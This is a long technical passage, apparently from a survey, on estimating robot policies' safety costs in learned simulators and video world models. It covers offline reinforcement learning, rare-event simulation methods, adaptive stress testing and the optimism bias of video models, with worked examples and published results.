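The failure comes from states that a rollout can reach only on its last step. The training algorithm uses the estimated values of these states to update earlier ones, but it never tries an action from them, so nothing corrects their values. The policy then learns to head for whichever of these states has the most overestimated value, and the error spreads to earlier states. In a small test environment, Sims and colleagues fixed the failure by supplying correct values for these states alone, which were 0.4 percent of the states in training. On the benchmark, the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10 and never exceeded the true rewards, but they would have had to reach about 100 million to explain the estimated values.

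The uncertainty penalties had apparently helped by accident, because the dynamics model is most uncertain far from the data, where these states also tend to lie. With perfect dynamics, the penalties are zero, so they give no protection. Sims and colleagues replace them with caution about the value function, and their method works with both learned and true dynamics. They describe model error as a separate problem, which mattered less here because the benchmark's dynamics models are very accurate.

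For a safety cost, the same fault would make the estimated cost of unexplored states too low. This affects an evaluator who reuses the value function from training as the cost estimate, but not one who rolls out the finished policy for the whole episode, because full rollouts don't need a value function to estimate the cost of the remaining steps. Comparing the two estimates can help locate an error. If the full rollouts give a much higher cost than the value function, the error is probably in the value function. If both give a low cost, both may contain the same error from the dynamics model.

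Longer rollouts depend less on the value function. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 90 percent after 10 steps but only 0.7 percent after 500. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* trains policies on rollouts that often last 64 to 512 steps, with no penalty for uncertainty. A rollout stops only when the 100 models in the ensemble disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. The average score on 12 simulated locomotion datasets was 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best explicitly cautious method. Lowering the limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log shortened the rollouts. Value estimates then rose far above the true returns, and the average score fell to 22.5.

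Training in an imperfect model therefore need not produce runaway estimates. But the method did poorly on mid-quality logs that cover a narrow range of behaviour, ranking among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets. Logs from careful operators are often similarly narrow. Two settings were also tuned for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, which an operator with only a log cannot do.

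### Testing the remedies

An evaluator can avoid selection bias by fixing the policy before estimating its safety cost, provided the new estimate's errors are independent of those that influenced the choice. In the example with 20 versions, a fresh estimate for the chosen one averages 10 and falls below the budget of 8 only 16 percent of the time. More rollouts in the old simulator do not provide a fresh estimate, because they keep the simulator's errors. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If a developer submits five such versions, each with its own fresh estimate, the chance that at least one passes is 58 percent.

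An evaluation model fitted to separate data has errors independent of the training model's. In the example with 100 places, such a model's estimate of the trained policy's cost would average 10, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Bastani and colleagues found that only 4 of the 53 articles they surveyed used this method. They recommend four samples as the most effective split, so that each model and each use of it has its own data.

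Training a second model on separate data does not help when both models are wrong in the same direction. For the shortcut from an earlier section, with a true hazard of 2 percent and 50 logged uses, the shrunken estimate averaged 0.48 percent. If the evaluator splits the log in half, each model is trained on about 25 uses and the average falls further below the true hazard, to 0.31 percent. The policy learns to take the shortcut in one model, and the other model also predicts a low hazard.

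A different type of model may not share the mistake. In the braking example, a model that averages the outcomes within narrow bands of braking force would put the chance of a collision in the top 1 percent of the range at about one half, while the straight line puts it near zero, a gap large enough to alert the evaluator. Each of the 53 articles, like the refugee simulation, used the same family of model for optimization and evaluation, so none of them shows how much changing the family would help in practice. Agreement between two types of model is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both learn from the same log. If human drivers took the shortcut only when nobody was there, it would look safe in every type of model.

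Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, change how the policy learns instead. Their method chooses a policy using a prediction model, then tests it by importance sampling on held-out outcomes. The choice considers both the expected improvement over the logging policy and the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. If a policy has a high z-score, the later test is likely to confirm its improvement.

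They work out the full set of best trade-offs between expected improvement and expected z-score. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the logging policy and chooses its actions partly at random. From there, increasing the expected improvement lowers the z-score. The test is less reliable for a policy far from the logging policy because it uses fewer records. In the warehouse, a candidate that raised the walkway's share of deliveries from 5 to 10 percent would give each logged walkway delivery a weight of 2, compared with 18 for the candidate in the first section.

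Because the final test uses recorded outcomes, an error in the prediction model can lead to a poor policy but cannot make that policy pass more easily. But the estimate no longer comes from rollouts alone, and the test uses importance sampling, which requires the logging policy's probabilities. The method is also designed for single decisions. Over a 100-step delivery, the importance weights would multiply across steps, so the test would have power only if the new policy stayed very close to the logging policy.

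## Searching a learned simulator for rare failures

Training a policy in a learned simulator tends to exploit errors that make the policy look safe. An evaluator can also keep the candidate policy fixed and search for conditions in which it fails. Serious failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary rollouts, so this search can reveal hazards that an average safety cost would miss. However, it can also find failures that could never happen in reality.

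### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

A disturbance is anything outside the policy's control that affects an episode, such as a worker's steps, a wet patch on the floor or a sensor error. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the policy fail. Rare-event simulation estimates how likely the policy is to fail when disturbances occur at their usual rates. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, also describe an intermediate task, finding the most probable failure.

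If $x$ is the sequence of disturbances in an episode and $p(x)$ is its probability, the probability of failure is

$$P = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the policy fails under } x\}\big]$$

If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, $P$ is also the expected undiscounted safety cost.

A successful falsification does not show that a policy is unsafe. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that testers can almost always reach some failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. The number of failures found also doesn't indicate how often failures occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the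 most severe. In the warehouse, a search might return 500 versions of a worker sprinting out from behind a rack even though the policy meets its safety-cost budget.

Both tasks need a graded measure of danger, because when every delivery ends without a collision, the outcomes alone don't show where to search next. A common choice is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle during the episode.

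### The price of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate $P$ is to run $n$ ordinary rollouts and count the failures. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) gives the relative error, the standard error divided by $P$, as approximately $1/\sqrt{nP}$. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability with a relative error of 10 percent therefore takes 100 million rollouts, which would contain about 100 failures. A million rollouts would have a 37 percent chance of containing no failures.

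Whether this is practical depends on the simulator's speed. Simulating 100 million deliveries takes 28 hours at a millisecond each, but 190 years if a video model needs a minute for each.

### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent and then corrects for the change. The evaluator draws disturbances from an altered distribution $q$ and weights each failure by how much more or less likely it was under the original one:

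$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the policy fails under } x_i\}$$

The first section applied such weights to logged episodes. Here they apply to simulated rollouts, so the evaluator knows both distributions.

Suppose a robot hits a parked cart only if its distance sensor overestimates the gap by more than 4.75 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about once in a million deliveries. The evaluator instead draws errors from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 standard deviations, so half of the rollouts end in a collision. A collision with an error of exactly 4.75 standard deviations gets a weight of about 0.000013, and collisions with larger errors get smaller weights. About 540 rollouts are then enough to estimate the collision rate with a relative error of 10 percent.

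The method can miss a second type of failure. Suppose the robot also swerves into a rack when the sensor underestimates the gap by more than 4.75 standard deviations. The true failure probability is then two in a million, but the altered distribution almost never produces such a large underestimate. The estimate would therefore stay at one in a million, with the same small standard error.

When an episode has hundreds of disturbances, nobody can choose a good $q$ by hand. The cross-entropy method learns one from simulations. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, use it as follows:

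1. Run a few thousand simulations, drawing disturbances from the ordinary distribution.
2. Pick out the most dangerous ones, for example the worst 1 percent.
3. Weight these by $p/q$ and fit a new distribution to them, blended with the current one.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the new distribution, so that each round's worst cases come closer to failure.
5. Run a fresh set of simulations with the best distribution found, and average the weighted failures.

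The ideal $q$ would produce only failures, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities, but constructing it requires knowing $P$. The cross-entropy method finds the closest match within a simpler family of distributions.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and instead copies the rollouts that come closest to failure. It began as a way to simulate particles passing through radiation shields. For the warehouse robot, the steps are:

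1. Choose a series of shrinking distances between the robot and the nearest worker, ending in contact, so that about one in ten rollouts that reach one level also reach the next.
2. Start 1,000 rollouts and run each until it reaches the first level or the delivery ends. Save the state of each rollout that reaches the level.
3. Draw 1,000 copies at random from the saved states and continue each, with fresh randomness, until it reaches the next level or ends.
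4. Repeat until the last level, and multiply the fractions that succeeded at each one.

With six levels and a success rate of 0.1 at each, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. L'Ecuyer and colleagues derive the squared relative error for an ideal case, where the levels are independent and every saved state has the same chance of reaching the next one. For $m$ levels with probability $p$ and $n$ rollouts each, it is approximately

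$$\frac{m(1-p)}{np} = \frac{6 \times 0.9}{1000 \times 0.1} = 0.054$$

The relative error is the square root, about 23 percent. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million rollouts to match the accuracy of these 6,000. Reducing the relative error to 10 percent would take 5,400 rollouts per level.

Splitting works less well on real problems because copies of the same rollout share a history. Suppose every collision comes from the one delivery in 10,000 that starts with a faulty sensor. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the 1,000 initial rollouts has the fault, and copying those rollouts cannot introduce it. Splitting also needs a model that samples its predictions, because copies of a state may otherwise all follow the same path.

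### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing turns the search for the most likely failure into a reinforcement learning problem. The learning agent controls the disturbances and tries to make the system under test fail. Lee and colleagues define its reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

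where $R_E$ is a bonus for a failure, $d$ is the miss distance and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance in the current state. The miss distance guides the agent before it has found any failure. The logarithms add up to the log of the whole sequence's probability, so the agent prefers likely failures. For example, it would choose five disturbances with a probability of 0.2 each, which total −8.0, over two with a probability of 0.01 each, which total −9.2.

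Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, using a traffic model fitted to radar records. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. The search agent chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so that figure is not a risk estimate. A later version of the system had a near mid-air collision in only 0.017 percent of about 6 million ordinary simulated encounters.

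Their search used a tree of possible disturbance sequences. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning takes less effort than tree search and finds failures that are more likely to occur.

### Measured gains on driving policies

O'Kelly and colleagues placed a self-driving policy among five other vehicles on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of highway. Physics software moved the cars, while neural networks trained to imitate recorded traffic controlled the other vehicles. The cross-entropy method searched over starting positions, speeds and 404 of the network weights. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling with the same number of simulations.

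The gain in precision was less consistent. For the rarest event tested on a policy that did not use cameras, 100,000 simulations gave an estimate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. Plain sampling with the same number gave 20 per million with a standard error of 14.1. But learning the altered distribution had taken another 500,000 simulations, and plain sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 4.6 per million, about half the method's. The method did better on a camera-based policy, where learning took only 20,000 simulations. After another 50,000 simulations for the estimate, its standard error for the rarest event was 18 per million, compared with 46 for plain sampling.

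The choice of danger measure affected which failures the search found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car. This made sideswipes score as more dangerous than front or rear collisions, so the search found many sideswipes.

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that make a car collide with another at an intersection. In each round, the model generated errors, a simulator ran them, and training continued on the 10% that came closest to a collision. The simulator was hand-written, so plain sampling from it gave the true failure rates. The hardest of four scenarios took 707 million simulations to produce 1,028 collisions.

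| Other car comes from | Collisions per million, plain sampling | Diffusion samples that collide | Cross-entropy samples that collide | Diffusion coverage | Cross-entropy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Coverage measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variety of true failures the samples include. The diffusion model's main advantage was that it generated more varied failures, since the cross-entropy method fitted a Gaussian and tended to settle on a few kinds. In the north scenario, the cross-entropy method produced more collisions per sample but covered fewer types. Wang and colleagues used the diffusion model to generate failures, not to estimate their probability, so it does not replace the 707 million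 simulations.

### False failures and missed hazards

These studies could trust the physics of their simulators. When the dynamics are learned, a search for failures can find the model's errors instead. Suppose a robot's true collision rate is one in a million deliveries, but in one of every 100,000 simulated deliveries the model also makes a worker jump two metres between time steps and land in the robot's path. The simulated rate is then 11 per million. Ten of every eleven simulated collisions are physically impossible, and a search for the most likely failure would return one of these jumps.

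Learned simulators can also lack real hazards. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found both missing and false hazards in neural simulators of a four-legged robot. Simulators trained on about 160 seconds of walking without a fall predicted falls in at most 0.2 percent of episodes for policies that fell in all 80 runs in a physics simulator. Another learned simulator predicted held-out physics data up to 100 steps ahead more accurately than the published model did, but a policy that walks reliably in the physics simulator fell in 39 percent of episodes in this learned simulator. Singh tested one robot with one gait and ran nothing on hardware.

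Video models of robots often miss the conditions that cause failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 60 pairs of similar scenes, where a small change to an object's position, orientation or size sharply altered a policy's success rate. In 95 percent of comparisons, the model understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the true success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Searching over bottle angles in these models would have given little reason for concern.

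A model trained without failures can still produce them. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows a video model, fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, generating realistic failures such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. These examples do not show whether the model gives failures the right probabilities.

### When a small probability is meaningless

A precise estimate of a rare event describes the simulator, and the simulator's error may be much larger than the event's probability. If the model misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability of whole episodes, then

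$$|P_{\text{model}} - P_{\text{real}}| \le \delta$$

Suppose the warehouse log has 10,000 deliveries of 100 steps, or a million transitions. Even if the evaluator could recognize every wrong prediction and found none, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per million steps at 95 percent confidence, or about 300 per million deliveries. If multilevel splitting gives a failure probability of one in a million per delivery, the true probability could be anywhere from zero to about 300 in a million. To support the estimate to within 10 percent, the error rate $\delta$ would have to be below one in ten million per delivery, or one in a billion per step. Confirming that would take about 3 billion error-free transitions, all from situations the candidate policy will face.

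The bound is a worst case, since many errors do not affect failures. Errors in the tails do affect them, though, and the tails are where the log has the least information. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) identifies poor knowledge of the tail as the main threat to such estimates, even when sampling error is negligible. With the thin-tailed clearance model from an earlier section, splitting would have accurately estimated the model's collision rate, but that rate was wrong.

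### Steering a trusted simulator

If a trusted simulator exists but is slow, a learned model can select which scenarios to run in it. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that predicts only the risk of failure. The network's scores guide which scenarios are collected for further training, and weights approximately correct for the changed mix of scenarios. Every scenario keeps some chance of selection, including those the network scores as safe. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) similarly uses an AI weather model to steer a physics-based climate model towards rare heat waves.

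With this approach, errors in the learned model waste simulations but do not create false failures. If the correction is exact, these errors do not bias the probability estimate either, though the search may still miss a hazard with a very low score. An operator who has only a log cannot use this approach and has to sort through the failures found in the learned simulator.

### Triage of simulated failures

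The evaluator can first check whether a failure is plausible given the data. Some checks are simple rules, such as rejecting any rollout where a worker moves faster than a person can run. Others measure how far the rollout strays from the log or how much an ensemble's members disagree about it. Singh found that disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but the range it implied contained only 4.6 percent of outcomes, while a calibrated range would contain 68 percent. An evaluator can therefore use disagreement to decide which failures to examine first, but can't take a cut-off directly from it. A check on whether the predicted joint angles matched the predicted joint speeds did no better than chance at raising an alarm during a rollout.

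One can also limit the search in advance. O'Kelly and colleagues let the average of each network weight move by at most 0.01, which kept the simulated drivers reasonably human. But real accidents are unusual too, so a strict limit can also exclude them. Similarly, discarding every unfamiliar rollout would remove real hazards along with the simulator's errors.

Expert review can catch errors in a failure's estimated probability. Lee and colleagues grouped their simulated near collisions by hand. In some, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these even rarer than the traffic model implied, because the simulator left out the early alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic. In others, three aircraft received conflicting instructions, which the system's developers confirmed as a known fault.

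The next step is to replay the failure in another simulator with the same starting state and disturbances. This can reveal failures that occur only in the learned simulator, such as the falls of Singh's walking policy, which did not recur in the physics simulator. Agreement is weak evidence if the second simulator was trained on the same log. A failure that does not recur may still be real, since the second simulator may leave out its cause, such as a wet floor.

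A physical test can show whether the policy fails in the conditions that the search found. The warehouse could send the robot around a corner at the candidate's speed, with a foam dummy in place of a worker. Such a test needs few trials even if the conditions are rare, because the testers create them. If the simulator predicts a collision in half of these runs and is correct, ten runs without a collision would have a probability of 0.1 percent. The evaluator still has to estimate from the log how often the conditions occur.

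Confirmed errors can also guide repairs to the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a critic to find where a simulator is wrong and concentrates further training there. In a test with a windy, narrow passage, this reduced the simulator's error inside the passage. Such repairs need new samples from the real environment.

Because triage only removes failures, it can only lower the estimated probability. In the example with the jumping worker, it would cut the simulated rate from 11 per million to the true rate of 1 per million. If the simulator also lacked a real hazard, triage would make the estimate too low. To find missing hazards, the evaluator has to look outside the simulator, for example in accident reports and records of emergency stops, and then check whether rollouts that start just before those events reproduce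 them.

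## Testing robot policies in learned video simulators

A robot that works from camera images needs a simulator that produces images. Developers of such robots increasingly use video world models because a conventional physics simulator requires someone to build every object and scene by hand. Most published tests measure how often a policy completes its task, so an evaluator who wants to estimate a safety cost has to infer harm from those results.

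### From a first frame to a verdict

The procedure is the rollout loop described earlier, with images in place of numerical states:

1. Take the first frame from each of the robot's cameras and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
2. Give both to the policy, which returns its next few actions.
3. Have the video model generate the frames that would follow those actions.
4. Give the newest frames to the policy, and repeat until the episode ends.
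5. Show the video to a judge, either a person or a vision-language model, who decides whether the robot completed the task.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, had people score 8-second episodes. Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, in *WorldGym*, used a vision-language model as the judge. According to *World-Gymnast* (2026), which evaluates policies in the same simulator, the judge gives five verdicts on each rollout of up to 40 steps, and the majority decides. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) adds that WorldGym's released code shows the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40. Those frames are enough to show whether an eggplant ended up in the pot. But a judge of safety would need all the frames, because these three would not show a gripper that struck someone's hand at frame 10 and moved on.

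The judge also makes mistakes. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested it on videos with known outcomes in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, which describes the first version of the WorldGym project. The judge recognized 95 percent of successes in videos from LIBERO, a conventional simulator of robot manipulation, but only 81 percent of successes by a real robot. It rarely mistook a failure for a success, so overall its errors make a policy look worse than it is.

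The loop above is closed because the policy reacts to the generated frames. Replaying recorded actions, as in an earlier section, tests how well the model predicts the consequences of those actions, but does not measure how often the policy would fail. In a closed loop, a policy that sees its gripper miss a cup may try again. But if the video model wrongly shows the cup in the gripper, the policy continues towards the shelf, and the rollout omits the second attempt.

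### When task failure can stand in for safety cost

A policy can fail at its task more often than another and still be safer. For example, two policies might move glass jars, with a cost of 1 for each broken jar. The first fails on 10 percent of attempts, always by closing its gripper on air, so its safety cost is zero. The second fails on 4 percent, always by dropping and breaking the jar, so its safety cost is 0.04 per attempt.

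The failure rate is a fair estimate of safety cost only if nearly every failure does harm, as with a robot that carries open containers of acid. If the judge counts every unsafe event as a failure, the failure rate is an upper limit on the share of unsafe episodes, but a judge of task success may not count them all.

Choromanski and colleagues also looked for unsafe behaviour directly. They used an image editor to add hazards to photographs of real scenes, and a version of the video model to fill in the views from the robot's other cameras. A language model discarded any scene without a hazard, and any in which the image or the request alone was enough to determine what was safe, leaving scenes where safety depended on what the policy did.

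When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, the robot did so without first removing a pair of scissors that could break the screen. A judge that checked only task success would have passed the second episode. Choromanski and colleagues then staged these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

This is falsification, a search for failures, so it doesn't measure how often these hazards occur or how many the video model missed. The props recreated only scenes where the model had predicted a hazard, so finding the missed hazards would require staging some of the scenes that looked safe in the video.

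### Agreement with real robots

The later version of WorldGym used 17 tasks with 10 starting frames each, and compared its results with published success rates from a real robot arm. Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, an online summary of the work, gives these figures for three openly available policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Success rate in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
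| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The simulated rates are all within 4 points of the real ones, and the correlation across individual tasks is 0.78. The model also ranked the policies correctly, but this was not a hard test because OpenVLA is more than 50 points ahead of the others. The real rates of the other two differ by 1.5 points, which is well within sampling noise at 170 trials each.

Choromanski and colleagues ran a larger comparison with eight versions of one policy for a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, on robot recordings, then ran each version on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the model and on real hardware. The simulated success rates ranked the eight versions accurately but were lower than the real ones.

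The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small toy or a large toy, or by asking the robot to handle an unfamiliar object. They rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world to check the predictions, which brought the total to more than 1,600 real trials. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. The model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success the most and toys the least. The videos also showed that many of the failures happened because the policy reached for an object from its training data instead of the unfamiliar one. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

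*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between its simulated results and RoboArena, a leaderboard of results from real robots. The comparison covers eight policies and 4,188 simulated episodes. A vision-language model judged the episodes using a written rubric.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares video models more broadly, using a benchmark built from 2,989 recorded trajectories of real robots on eight tasks. The researchers collected 324,000 simulated segments from more than 100 teams in a public competition, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments each. Three annotators scored each episode from 0 to 3. Episodes with a correct outcome received 2 or 3, the others received 0 or 1, and the higher score in each pair went to more realistic videos. The models that evaluated policies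 best were those that followed the robot's actions consistently over long episodes, not necessarily those with the most realistic frames.

This score does not distinguish a real failure that the model shows as a success from a real success that it shows as a failure. The first error is the dangerous one for safety, so an evaluator using such a benchmark to choose a simulator would need to count the two separately.

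High agreement between simulated and real-world results also depends on which policies the developers tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

Some high correlations come from comparing a video model with another simulator. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The model can generate coherent episodes of up to 105 seconds, compared with 8 seconds in the Veo experiments. The success rates it predicts have a correlation of 0.99 with those in LIBERO, a physics simulator, so the model can reproduce that simulator's results. Errors in how LIBERO simulates friction or soft objects would not lower this correlation.

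### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

Two kinds of error push simulated success rates in opposite directions. When the video model distorts an object or makes it vanish, a successful attempt can turn into a failure. When the model shows the robot completing a task that its actions would fail to complete in reality, a failure turns into a success. The first error has more chances to affect strong policies, because they succeed more often, and the second has more chances to affect weak ones.

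Quevedo, Liang and Yang observed both effects in one experiment. They used LIBERO as the true environment and OpenVLA as the policy, and OpenVLA had also produced some of the video model's training data. They then added increasingly strong random noise to the policy's actions, which moved the policy away from that data.

| Policy | Tasks | True success rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
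| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| With noise of 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

The model underestimated the familiar policy's success rate by 16 to 31 percentage points and overestimated the noisy policies' rates by 12 to 41. The judge's errors explain little of the underestimate. If the judge missed 5 percent of successes on the spatial tasks, the estimate for those tasks would fall from 91 to about 86 percent, still well above the model's estimate of 69.

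Quevedo and colleagues point out that the model ordered the three noisy policies correctly. However, averaged over the four kinds of task, the original policy succeeded about two thirds of the time in LIBERO and 42 percent of the time in the video model. The policy with a little noise succeeded 9 percent of the time in LIBERO and 50 percent in the video model. An evaluator relying on these estimates would have preferred the noisy policy, although standard errors of about 15 points on some of them leave the order uncertain.

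Where failures are harmful, underrating a strong policy overstates its safety cost, which is less dangerous than understating it. But an operator can't count on the estimate to err in this direction for a candidate that behaves differently from the logging policy. In this experiment, the slightly noisy policy had an estimated failure rate of 50 percent and a true failure rate of 91 percent.

### Successes that did not happen

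*MiraBench* calls the second kind of error optimism bias, and defines it as the share of failing action sequences for which the generated video shows success. It alters successful recorded action sequences in one of six ways that should cause failure: the gripper holds too weakly, releases too early, lets the object slip, shakes on contact, tilts at the wrist or overshoots as it approaches. Optimism bias was pervasive across 12 video model configurations. Larger models did not reliably follow actions better, and the realism of a model's images was a poor guide to whether it followed its actions. Robot training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

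In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case, in which an object rises with a gripper that missed it. They altered recorded actions in 160 test cases, and three annotators checked the generated videos for impossible interactions of this kind. The table shows the results alongside a standard measure of how closely each model reproduces recorded videos (higher is better).

| Video model | Similarity to recordings (PSNR) | Videos with impossible interactions |
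|---|---|---|
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.2 | 48.1% |
| Genie Envisioner | 20.7 | 54.4% |
| DreamDojo | 19.3 | 16.3% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.9 | 7.5% |
| DreamTrue before its final training | 22.7 | 48.1% |
| DreamTrue after its final training | 23.1 | 6.3% |

Before its final training, DreamTrue reproduced recordings better than the four earlier models but showed impossible interactions in almost half of the videos. A developer who chose a simulator by image similarity would have missed this problem. The last column counts all impossible interactions, including objects that hang in the air, not only invented successes.

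Xu and colleagues tested whether their robot model overrates action sequences that fail. The model gives each sequence a success value between 0 and 1, and they ran altered sequences in LIBERO to confirm which ones failed. After training on the standard data, the model gave 80 percent of 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5. It also gave 31 percent of successful sequences a value of 0.5 or below. Its values therefore barely separated success from failure, so optimism was not its only problem. In a test with a real robot arm moving a cup, a different video model trained only on successes predicted a final image closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failing sequences.

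### How policies fail

A video model can predict the right number of failures and still get the kind of failure wrong. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared seven video models with reference runs of the same policies in closed loop. The reference runs comprised 6,500 in a conventional simulator, covering 30 tasks, and 400 on a real humanoid robot, covering two tasks. They sorted the failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the correct object, and recorded the stage of the task at which each failure happened.

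In the simulator for two-armed robots, the models' frequencies for the two kinds of error were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. All seven models, including the one that best predicted overall success rates, were also poor at predicting which policies failed at which stage. In one example, the robot grasped a cloth and dropped it in the reference run, but reached for the basket in the generated video.

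For a safety cost, this error can matter as much as a wrong failure rate. Suppose a policy drops the bin on 15 percent of lifts and never grips it on another 5 percent. If the video model reverses these two figures, it still predicts the correct success rate of 80 percent. But with a cost of 1 for each dropped bin, its estimated cost is 0.05 per lift when the true cost is 0.15. The same models also understated the effect of small scene changes, as the previous section described.

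### Training on failures

Adding failures to the training data is the obvious remedy, and the results depend on where those failures come from. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected them from a robot running without supervision for up to eight hours. A vision-language model proposed tasks with varied wording, and a robot policy attempted them. The policy often responded unpredictably to unusual wording, so the recordings included many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

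Yin and colleagues compared a video model trained on six hours of play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. The play-trained model's image error was about 2 percent lower on successful episodes, 14 percent lower on collisions and about 18 percent lower on missed grasps. Training on five times as much play cut the error on successes by a further 13 percent but did not reduce the error on collisions. They also report gains of up to 40 percent in failure prediction and policy evaluation, and a strong correlation between estimated and real performance.

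Limits on the robot's joints and workspace prevented drastic movements during play. A model trained on data from this play can learn what a clumsy grasp looks like, but not what happens when an arm swings at full speed into a shelf.

Xu and colleagues altered the actions in successful demonstrations by varying amounts, ran the altered sequences to see which ones failed, and trained the model on both the failures and the sequences that still succeeded. Across four training runs, the share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5 fell from 80 percent to between 30 and 43 percent. On the real robot arm, failing sequences with success-like predictions fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

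Human raters found fewer successes in the generated videos than the automatic measure did. Three raters judged the first 15 cases without knowing which model had made each video. They saw success in eight videos from a model trained only on successes and in none from the repaired model. The corresponding counts from the automatic measure were 13 and 6.

How much the added failures helped depended on their source. Adding 140 failures of the robot's own policy barely helped the model tell success from failure. With 140 failures from altered demonstrations and the same amount of training, the average gap between the values of successful and failing sequences was about nine times as large. Xu and colleagues do not conclude that policy failures are useless in general, because the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

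The repaired model detected more failures, but it also raised more false alarms. The share of successful sequences with a value of 0.5 or below rose from 31 to 38 percent. If an evaluator counted every value of 0.5 or below as a failure and these error rates carried over to a new policy, the effect on the estimated failure rate could be calculated with the tilt alarm formula from an earlier section.

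| True failure rate | Estimate before the repair | Estimate after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 57% |

Before the repair, the model flagged successes more often than failures, so the riskiest policy would look the safest. The repair puts the policies in the right order, but a policy that fails on 5 percent of tasks still appears to fail on 40 percent. The correction for the tilt alarm would work here too, but it would multiply any error in the estimated rate by about three. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the repaired model ranks policies correctly.

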